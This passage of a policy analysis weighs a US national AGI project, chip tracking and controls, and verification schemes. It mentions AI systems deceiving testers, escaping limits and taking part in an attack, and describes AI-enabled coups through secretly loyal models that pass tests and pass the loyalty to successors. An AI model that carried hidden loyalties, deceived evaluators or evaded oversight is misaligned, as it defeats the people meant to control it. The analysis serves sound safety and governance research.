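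Nationalisation would be the hardest to carry out and might add little. Google's AI researchers work inside a company worth trillions of dollars, and many of its other products depend on their models, so a forced purchase would probably bring years of lawsuits. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes an easier route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts that promote national defence and control where essential supplies go. Without buying any company, the government could reserve so many chips for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

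### Where the idea came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea in June 2024 in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. Only the government, he thought, could keep foreign spies out and maintain a proper chain of command. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture, and the core researchers to move to a secure site. He hoped that a lead of a year or two, instead of a month or two, would leave time to make the technology safe.

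That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI supplies under defence procurement rules. Despite the program's name, it did not ask for a single laboratory. Aschenbrenner had predicted a project that would end the race between American companies, but the commission's plan would mostly have paid them to develop AI faster.

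### What the government has set up so far

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project in name. His order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025). The Department of Energy leads the work and is building a platform that connects researchers with government supercomputers and scientific data, to train AI models for science and develop agents that test hypotheses.

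In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission (EIN Presswire's copy of the official press release, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Twenty federal agencies now take part, and one of the mission's 33 challenges is speeding up the design of weapons components. The Defense Department expects to contribute more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October the mission had selected 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

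These sums are small compared with the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took about 0.4% of American output in a single year. The same share today would be more than $120 billion. AI companies plan to spend several times that amount a year on data centres. The Genesis Mission is public funding for the use of AI in science, and its backers do not present it as a project to build AGI.

The White House has also tried to coordinate the companies. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. They promised internal evaluations of their models, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This could reduce racing a little, because a company risks less by being careful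 if its competitors have promised the same. But Trump calls the accord "morally binding", and it seems to have no legal force.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harms of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The group will also consider whether companies should have to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gives the group a role in enforcing the accord.

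The force is a committee of officials with some outside participants. It has no known plans to train models, but it aims to keep the United States ahead. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the administration decided to centralise AGI development, this group would be an obvious choice to plan it.

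### What a single project could achieve

The main benefit would be ending the race between American companies. Suppose the two leading companies are two months apart and China is eight months behind, as IFP estimates. The leading company can do at most two months of extra safety work before its American competitor overtakes it. If all the American companies joined one project, it could do up to eight months of extra safety work before China overtook it.

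The project could also combine AI developers' chips. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, tripling the leading developer's compute equals about five months of progress. The project could use this time for safety research, or it could reach superintelligence five months sooner.

A project without domestic competitors could also stop more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could set a single list of conditions for pausing, without the risk that the least careful company would gain an advantage. Company policies are weaker in this respect. The Anthropic policy she cites let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

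Better security is a weaker argument for centralisation. A single project would have fewer sites to protect, could use government vetting, and could more easily justify the cost of SL5 data centres. But it would put the most valuable work in one place, and Soviet spies stole secrets from the original Manhattan Project. The government could give companies much of the same help without merging them.

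### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the two premises used to justify a race to build superintelligence, but argues that they make the race too dangerous. The premises are that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

The first danger they see is a preventive attack. A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so China might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

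Spying creates a further dilemma. If China can steal the project's results, the United States gains no lasting lead. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid serious danger:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then the United States has no rival to race against.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need huge data centres, a large supply chain and many researchers.
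- China expects to win the race itself. This requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The list is too short to establish that Chinese leaders would attack. Even if they accepted both premises and wanted to attack, they might hold back because they expected an attack to fail or to bring nuclear retaliation.

Rendall and colleagues describe another way a race could lead to war. A weaker country that was falling behind might let AI make some decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a launch. An American project could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if China never considered a preventive attack.

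The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that could overpower every army would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that losing control is more likely if the first premise is true. A country would probably gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved too fast for others to keep up. The same speed would leave researchers little time to work out how to control it, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail. This argument is more persuasive than the one about war because it doesn't depend on guessing how China would react.

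Third, they argue that a successful project could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. Supporters of a national project often say that China will race whatever the United States does, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The paper illustrates the trust dilemma with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

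| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

With these numbers, the United States is better off holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that China will too. Imperfect verification could therefore be enough, as long as it kept each government more than 11% confident that the other would hold back.

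But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2, because the winner would still risk war, an uncontrolled AI and the loss of its democracy. If winning alone were worth 8, the United States would need to be at least 33% confident that China would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. An official who is sure that American engineers can control a superintelligence may well value winning that highly.

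In the other example, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, unless an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

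Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is feasible because inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. This was more plausible in December 2024, when they wrote the paper, because commercial models have since become much better at programming, and so at AI research. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. A single national project would at least give inspectors fewer places to visit than several competing companies would.

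### How much China might speed up

If Rendall and his co-authors are right that China is not yet set on racing, an American project could do real harm by persuading Chinese leaders to race. The project would provoke little additional effort if China were already racing as fast as it could.

Even so, China would have to speed up a lot to cancel the benefit of ending the domestic race. In the example above, a merger raises the safety margin from two months to eight. To cancel those six extra months, China would need about three and a half times the compute it would otherwise have had, which would be difficult while it is short of advanced chips. China could also respond by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. And a merger would not improve safety if the president used the whole lead to develop AI faster.

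The danger of provoking China depends on what a Manhattan Project for AI is meant to achieve. *The Manhattan Trap* distinguishes a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology, and the Genesis Mission looks much more like the second. Since September, the administration has made this difference harder to see from abroad by telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. A Chinese analyst can't tell from that name alone whether an American programme is trying to build superintelligence or help chemists with their research.

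The United States has misjudged such races before. The scientists who urged it to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first, but in 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale effort. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By 1961 it had found four Soviet missiles, when the United States had about forty. In both cases, the fear of falling behind led the United States to build a dangerous weapon sooner.

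### Could the government run it?

Marsh doubts that the government would build AGI as competently as private companies. The original Manhattan Project is a weak counterexample because the army relied heavily on outside organisations. It tested a bomb less than three years after taking charge in September 1942, but DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos.

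An AGI project would also differ from the Manhattan Project because companies already employ most of the leading AI researchers and own most of the chips, whereas there was no atomic bomb industry in 1942. Government salaries would not attract many of those researchers, and security clearance requirements would exclude others. Contracting with the companies would avoid some of these problems, which is one reason to expect the government to choose that version.

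Merging several companies would be disruptive even if their managers cooperated, because the companies use different software, chips and research methods. If combining their compute gained five months but the reorganisation took six, the project would begin a month behind where the best company would have been. It would also lose the benefit of several teams trying different approaches. If its leaders chose the wrong method, there would be no American competitor whose results could show them the mistake.

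A slow project might do no harm. If the main danger is that AI arrives before anyone can control it, a delay of a few months is welcome, as long as China does not take the lead and use it recklessly. Incompetence at security or testing would be much worse than slowness. A project that was good at acquiring chips but bad at noticing when a model was deceiving its testers would reach the dangerous stage sooner and less prepared.

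### Would safety come second?

A government that starts a project to beat China has already decided that speed matters. Trump has said he is not looking to give up any of the American lead, and Clayton's remark about being first suggests the same priorities. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, but they came to consider this extremely unlikely, and the test went ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project's leaders might have accepted less risk if they had known how little progress Germany had made.

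Secrecy would remove some of the pressures that make companies careful. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, lose customers or see its staff complain in public. A classified project would have no customers, and its staff could go to prison for talking to a journalist.

On the other hand, a government doesn't need to earn money from each new model, so it could stop for six months without missing a payment to investors. A single project could therefore be far more cautious than any company if the president took the danger seriously, though it could be more reckless if the president didn't. Centralisation would make it matter more who is in office, and the next president might not share this one's views.

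### Three routes to a coup

The fullest account of how AI could help a few people seize power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought. They note that a coup needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could make those people unnecessary in three ways.

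The first is open loyalty. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. This could happen gradually and for respectable reasons, such as the systems being cheaper and faster than people. By the time he gave an illegal order, there might be nobody left in the chain of command able to refuse it.

Someone inside an AI project could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and it might still behave perfectly in every test. Once AI systems build their successors, the model could pass this loyalty on. The armed forces might then buy robots or software that would turn against the government on his command.

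The third route is exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. A few people could use such an AI to win political fights and gain control of institutions over months or years, until they were strong enough to take over openly.

A single government project would make exclusive access much easier, since nobody outside it would have comparable AI. It would also combine the different routes to a coup, because the president already commands the armed forces and would control the only organisation able to build or check the AI systems they use. A company's chief executive, by contrast, might plant a secret loyalty in a model but would still have to get the armed forces to use it. Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and to design any central project to prevent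 coups.

Katzke and Futerman compare a superintelligence to a soldier, who should refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above the instructions of the people running it. They doubt that a fast, secret project would leave enough time to decide on those principles or give the public any say in them.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had earlier compared the alternatives in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought published in December 2024. They thought it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but leaned against it, mainly because it would concentrate power. They expected a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, but thought it might intensify the race with China. Its effect on security was uncertain, because China might try harder to steal from a national project.

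Supporters of a single project have two good replies. The first is that company control already concentrates power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of technology companies now train the frontier models. Their chief executives are unelected, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot overrule him. The second is that inspectors, auditors and congressional committees could watch one project more closely than several companies with different systems and large legal teams.

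Several companies can be safer than a single project, even if they create more opportunities for abuse, because other companies' AI could help to defeat an attempt to seize power. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that each of five companies has a 2% chance of being used in such an attempt, and that other companies' AI would help to defeat nine attempts in ten. The chance of a successful takeover is then about 1%. If a single project has a 4% chance of an attempt, and half of such attempts would succeed, its risk is 2%. Better oversight would have to halve the project's chance of an attempt to match the companies' risk.

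Companies can keep one another in check only while they are close competitors. If one got far ahead, the others could no longer keep it in check, and it would have the power of a national project with less public oversight. This could happen in an intelligence explosion, when a few months' lead might be worth much more than it is today. However, close competition also leaves companies little time for safety. A single project would avoid that pressure by giving up the checks that competitors provide.

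### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asks what would make such a project safer if it went ahead, and proposes seven features based partly on interviews with experts:

1. **Reporting dangers quickly.** Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever it showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings could follow the model of CRITIC, a US system for sending vital intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could argue their case anonymously through a representative.
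2. **Pausing.** Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. Before each major stage, staff would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue.
3. **A board with legal power.** Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts that could forbid the project to train a larger model or use one for certain kinds of research. The most serious decisions would need more than a simple majority. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others.
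4. **Audits and risk estimates.** A special inspector general could check whether the project followed its rules and whether its safety methods worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people who wanted to continue did not also calculate the risk.
5. **Intelligence and crisis planning.** A separate body would track Chinese progress and prepare for emergencies. These include an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model and an attempted coup inside the project.
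6. **Verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement. It could work outside the most secret part of the project and with other countries.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board would approve rules on how much authority AI researchers could have and how far they could speed up the work. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it.

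The pause rule shows how much these features would slow an urgent project. If a junior engineer can stop a training run, so can a spy or someone who opposes the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of sabotage because a committee might not be able to meet in time to stop a dangerous model. To limit the damage, she would require senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour.

The required safety evidence would slow the project far more. She expects researchers will not know how to produce it for models much more capable than today's, so following the rules would mean long pauses and delay AGI. A government that had started the project to win a race would be under great pressure to weaken the rules. A board created by Congress could resist that pressure better than one the president could abolish.

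Separating intelligence work from AI development would also be important. People who want to build AGI quickly have a motive to exaggerate Chinese progress, and the resulting alarm could persuade the board to accept more risk. The Super Intelligence Force already mixes the two roles to some extent, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that assess Chinese AI and also leads a group whose task is to keep the United States ahead.

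The proposals do least to address the concentration of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse treats as largely outside her scope. The board could block the training of an unsafe model, but it could not stop a president from misusing a safe one. Her plan for responding to a coup involves shutting systems down or calling in the armed forces. This would help against rebellious project staff, but a president leading the coup would command those forces.

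## Changes of design that make harm less likely

Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features would make a national AI project less dangerous without cancelling it, and governments could change the other disputed policies in similar ways. Most of the proposed changes either let outsiders see more or limit what a government can do. Several depend on technology that barely exists, and some could also cause harm.

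### A registry of chips

A chip registry would list every AI chip above a certain performance level, with its location and owner. It would reduce the uncertainty that smuggling creates about how many chips China has. Marsh thinks the United States could start one without foreign help. It could use the Defense Production Act to collect information from American owners, while intelligence agencies searched for foreign data centres. The United States and China could compare their registries later.

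IFP would start by having chipmakers keep track of their customers and pass the information to BIS. This needs no new technology, and Nvidia already has many of the records. But sales records show only where a chip went first.

A good registry could also serve as a target list. If Chinese spies stole the American one, China would know where to attack, and it would have the same worry about declaring its own chips. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so the danger is mainly to smaller or hidden ones, which a registry most needs to cover. The two governments could exchange encrypted lists and unlock only the entries that inspectors chose to check. Neither could then change its list after learning where the inspectors were going.

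### Working out where a chip is

Location attestation means getting a chip to prove roughly where it is. The most promising method times the chip's replies to a signal, or "ping":

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, in a form that is hard to copy.
2. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it straight back.
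4. The server measures the delay. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds has come from at most 500 kilometres away.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can add delay to make the chip seem further away, but can't get below that minimum to make it seem nearer.

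The method fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because a computer beside the server could then answer for that chip while it is in China. Slow networks cause false alarms. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected data centre in Malaysia, so the scheme needs servers near the places where the chips are supposed to be.

An offline chip doesn't respond to pings. Pings would have revealed nothing about the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong until someone plugged them in, and pings would not work in an air-gapped SL5 data centre. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass the test.

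*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100. That is encouraging, but it is harder to make the checks withstand a smuggler who has physical access to the chip. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that pings would be the cheapest way to check locations, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

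### Tracking in products and in law

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for companies that refuse, and the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is equivalent to about 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will make this year.

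If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, chipmakers would have to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), chipmakers could use pings, audits at the customer's site, or declarations from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips. Audits and declarations would also work for offline chips.

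In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its announcement two weeks later makes the association's objection harder to believe.

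The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a bill to give Congress more say over chip exports. The Trump administration had not endorsed any of the three by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Huizenga (2026), the Chip Security Act's Republican sponsor in the House, proposed an amendment to the House's defence bill that would begin with a study of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them.

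Congress had not passed the measures by 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass as high as 65% in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). A year earlier, a bill to give American buyers priority for chips was dropped from the final defence bill after Jensen Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

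### Could tracking backfire?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give hackers a new way to attack the systems that use these chips. A ping requires only a short signed reply, so a careful design should add little risk, but software that also collects data about the server gives hackers more to attack.

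A clause in the bill would prevent regulators from using the law to demand an off switch, but it would not stop a chipmaker from adding one. Under the clause, which supporters cite in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, nobody may read the law as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than the ban on hidden off switches that supporters say the bill contains.

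Infobae reports that Foster wants a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before they could connect. This could make smuggled chips useless, while the current bill would only reveal their location. But the licence check might also give a hacker, or a president in a trade dispute, a way to shut down an ally's data centres.

Foreign buyers already worry about trackers in American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. If trackers drive customers to Huawei, the United States will know less about where the world's chips are. For now Huawei can't make enough chips even for China, so buyers elsewhere have few alternatives.

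### Easier licences for chips that can be checked

Governments could make tracking more attractive by offering faster or more generous export licences for chips that have it. Marsh is more enthusiastic about this than about ordinary chip controls, because it would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop hardware-enabled mechanisms. He suggests combining tighter controls on chip-making equipment with looser ones on chips whose location or use inspectors can verify. Since November the United States has been able to offer this incentive on more exports, because shipments to Malaysia and four other countries now need a licence.

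IFP also thinks location checks could allow more exports, but to allies and partners. It opposes selling more advanced chips to China, partly because they are scarce, so each one sold there leaves one fewer for American organisations. Tracked chips in China are easier to count than smuggled ones, but they still add to the country's computing power. Selling such chips to China therefore makes more sense if a deal is likely than if a race is likely.

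Some proposed mechanisms would limit what a chip can do as well as report where it is. These could allow chips to be sold to China on condition that they never train a frontier model. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most adaptable designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, may need "several years" of development. Until then, offering easier licences can help a government learn where chips are but gives it little control over how they are used.

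### Why Chinese chips fall outside the scheme

Congress can't order Huawei to put a key in its chips, and Huawei doesn't send BIS its sales records. In proposing its registry, IFP assumes that tighter equipment controls will leave American companies making virtually all AI chips. That is roughly true worldwide, since Huawei's output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but it is much less true of China, whose chips are the most important for the registry to count. If China had computing power equal to 3 million H100s, Huawei's production in 2026 alone would account for nearly 30% of it.

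Beijing would have to declare Chinese-made chips itself and let foreigners check, for instance by counting wafers at SMIC's factories. Without its consent, American agencies would have to rely on spies, satellites and records of equipment sales. This gap in the registry will widen as Chinese chips replace American ones, so a registry is more useful for a deal made soon than for one made in the 2030s.

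### Reports and visitors at secure sites

The operators of a secure data centre can keep model weights secret and still report to a regulator on what is happening inside. The most useful facts would be how much computing power goes to AI research, how much of that research AI systems do without supervision, and whether any model has tried to escape its limits. These would fit on a page, so even the slow connection out of an SL5 enclave could carry them.

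IFP wants Congress to require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. Some state laws already do part of this. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law was written for a classified federal project, which would probably need its own reporting rules.

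A company may report dishonestly on its own systems, so outside evaluators would need to examine them directly. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a partial precedent. It established how many of OpenAI's agents had taken part, but only after the attack. At an SL5 site, evaluators would have to work inside the building because the model could not leave it. They would need either government vetting or an escort, and a government that controls the vetting could exclude its critics. One solution would be to let security staff remove technical secrets from the evaluators' findings but not change the conclusions.

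Another idea is to have an AI inspector examine confidential records, give a minimal answer such as whether the company had broken an agreement, and then erase its memory. A human visitor would then have much less to steal. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and nobody can yet reliably detect a model with a secret loyalty.

Disclosure to a regulator could also do harm. The regulator's office would probably be easier to hack than an SL5 data centre, and a leaked report that an American company was pulling far ahead might alarm the Chinese government. This is a reason to keep the reports short and protect them well.

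### Data centres that can run models but not train them

If the only way to enforce a limit on training were to unplug data centres, AI companies would lose most of their income and fight any agreement. Marsh therefore proposes a package of equipment that would let a data centre run models from an approved list but not train new ones. He wants the government to pay for prototypes and test them in small American data centres. The government could then require new data centres to be quick to convert, and could train a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

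No such package exists yet, but IFP describes several technologies that could contribute to one. Power meters could show whether chips were training a model or running one. Features inside the chips could confirm what software they were running. Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work on equipment they trusted and check whether the results matched its records.

Rerunning a small sample of jobs can be a powerful way to catch cheating. If a cheat disguised a training run as 500 ordinary jobs and inspectors reran 1% of all jobs, the chance of missing every disguised job would be about 0.7% (0.99 to the power of 500). With only 50 disguised jobs, it would be about 61%. The check also depends on a complete record of the work, so inspectors would want meters as well.

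By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this kind of verification. IFP says a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend. It suggests a competition in which teams run real AI work under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. That seems the right sort of test, because nobody in an ordinary demonstration wants to break the rules.

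Even with a perfect package, a run-only site could still help train new models. In much modern training, a model attempts millions of problems and its weights are then adjusted according to the results. A run-only site could generate the attempts and send them to a hidden site for the adjustment. An approved model could also do AI research, so the approved list would have to leave out models that were too good at research, or inspectors would have to limit what companies used them for.

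Whoever controlled the list would also decide which companies could sell AI, and an attacker who took over the equipment might be able to stop a country's data centres from running anything. Developing the package carries little of this risk, but installing it everywhere before there is an agreement to enforce carries much more, so Marsh's plan to prepare first and convert later is sensible.

### Promises of restraint

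A country could make its sabotage forces or its national AI project less frightening by promising not to use a decisive advantage to destroy a rival, the kind of promise that Patell and Guest examine. The costly signals they describe would make the promise more believable by requiring the country to give something up, but most such sacrifices would not stop a government that secretly meant to attack.

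In this invented example, an aggressive American government would gain 100 units by using its advantage against China. The table shows how well it would do if it faced different kinds of losses.

| Cost | Result if it attacks | Result if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 120 spent whatever it does | −20 | −120 |
| Damage of 20 to its reputation if it attacks | 80 | 0 |
| Deposit of 120, lost if it attacks | −20 | 0 |

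Money that the aggressive government spends whether or not it attacks, now or in later instalments, doesn't affect its choice, because it would still be 100 units better off attacking. It would also have good reason to pay, because looking harmless protects it from a preventive attack while it builds its lead. Only a penalty for breaking the promise can help, and it has to be larger than the gain from attacking.

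Patell and Guest suggest a deposit held by a third party, and think AI chips might be the best choice. The United States would place many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. To take them back by force, the United States would have to attack the host and its own rival at the same time.

The deposit is hard to reconcile with SL5 security and export controls, because a host able to destroy the chips could also tamper with them or let Chinese engineers in. The chips might also be easier to attack than those at home, as Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were.

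The greatest doubt is whether any penalty would still be effective after a large shift in power. A trillion dollars is about 3% of America's yearly output, but would be about 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. They accept that a sum large enough to restrain an aggressive government might be politically impossible.

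A stronger approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the attack impossible. The United States could build only AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or that refuse to help with an attack. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and China would have to be sure that no secret model existed. An AI good at ordinary science might still help invent a decisive weapon. Each model would also have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped build. A method that fixed an AI's aims so firmly could stop people from correcting a dangerous mistake, or make a bad leader's choices permanent.

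Weapons could have built-in limits too. In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed weapons that would fire only after detecting an attack. But both sides would have a motive to fool the sensors, and a country with enough ordinary weapons could use those instead. A limit on where a weapon can go is easier to build and check than one that depends on who attacked first.

These promises cover only a rival's survival, so they would still allow the United States to disable a Chinese training run. Ruling that out would take a separate commitment, such as the mutual pledge Mazarr favours not to attack AI projects. Congress could make a pledge more credible by tightening its oversight of secret operations. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but can delay the notice or limit it to eight senior members of Congress. Since 2018 the law has treated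 secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, outside the covert-action rules, so a reform of those rules alone would miss the most likely form of sabotage.

Patell and Guest think several weak measures together could reassure China if it were unsure of its prospects. But even modest steps could backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were close. They expect the reassurance to outweigh the alarm, since a new rule is weak evidence that a decisive weapon exists.

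## How analysts weigh the benefits against the harms

The table compares the five disputed measures. The fourth column gives the circumstances in which each would probably do more harm than good.

| Measure | Intended benefit | Main way it could backfire | When harm is likely to outweigh benefit | Can it be undone? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 data centres | Stop states stealing models | Outsiders lose sight of progress and accidents | Nobody outside gets reports or access | Mostly, if the builders planned for inspectors | Good on how theft works, thin on how often it happens |
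| Sabotage capability | Delay or deter a rival's dangerous project | The rival hides its work, speeds up or hits back | The rival has years to protect its sites | Yes before an attack, no afterwards | A few nuclear cases, war games and theory |
| Chip controls | Preserve the American lead | More smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which are hard to count | A deal is within reach, or dangerous AI is far off | The rule can, but China's reaction may not | Good on chip numbers, weak on Beijing's motives |
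| Equipment controls | Slow Chinese chip factories | China learns to make its own machines sooner | Dangerous AI is a decade or more away | Only partly, because engineers keep what they learn | Good on current output, weak on what China would have done anyway |
| Manhattan Project for AI | End the race between American companies | A few people gain unchecked power, or China starts racing | The president wants speed and no outside body can stop the project | With great difficulty | Mostly analogy and argument |

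Governments can cancel a policy much more easily than they can undo its effects. When Washington relaxed its ban on the H200 chip, for example, Beijing restricted imports of it. If the United States disbanded a secret cyber unit, China would have no way of knowing and might keep reacting as if the unit still existed. Closing a national AI project after two years would not bring back the companies it had absorbed.

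The evidence is best on things analysts can count, such as chips and factories. It is much weaker on how governments would respond, which usually determines whether these policies help or harm.

### How the measures affect one another

The US government could adopt several of these measures at once, but some would undermine others. Secure data centres conflict most clearly with deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher point out that threats of sabotage can keep AI development slow only if security is good enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. That is roughly Security Level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, so Level 5 sites in one country would weaken its rivals' threats.

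Barnett and Scher don't consider a world of mutual sabotage threats very safe, even with security at the right level. They rate the risk of war as high, the risks of loss of control and lock-in as moderate, and the risk of misuse as low.

Securing only some companies may achieve little. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If ten companies have similar models and three become impossible to steal from, a spy can target one of the other seven. A national project would solve this by leaving only one frontier developer to protect. But SL5 security would hide that project's leaders from most of the people who might notice if they abused their power.

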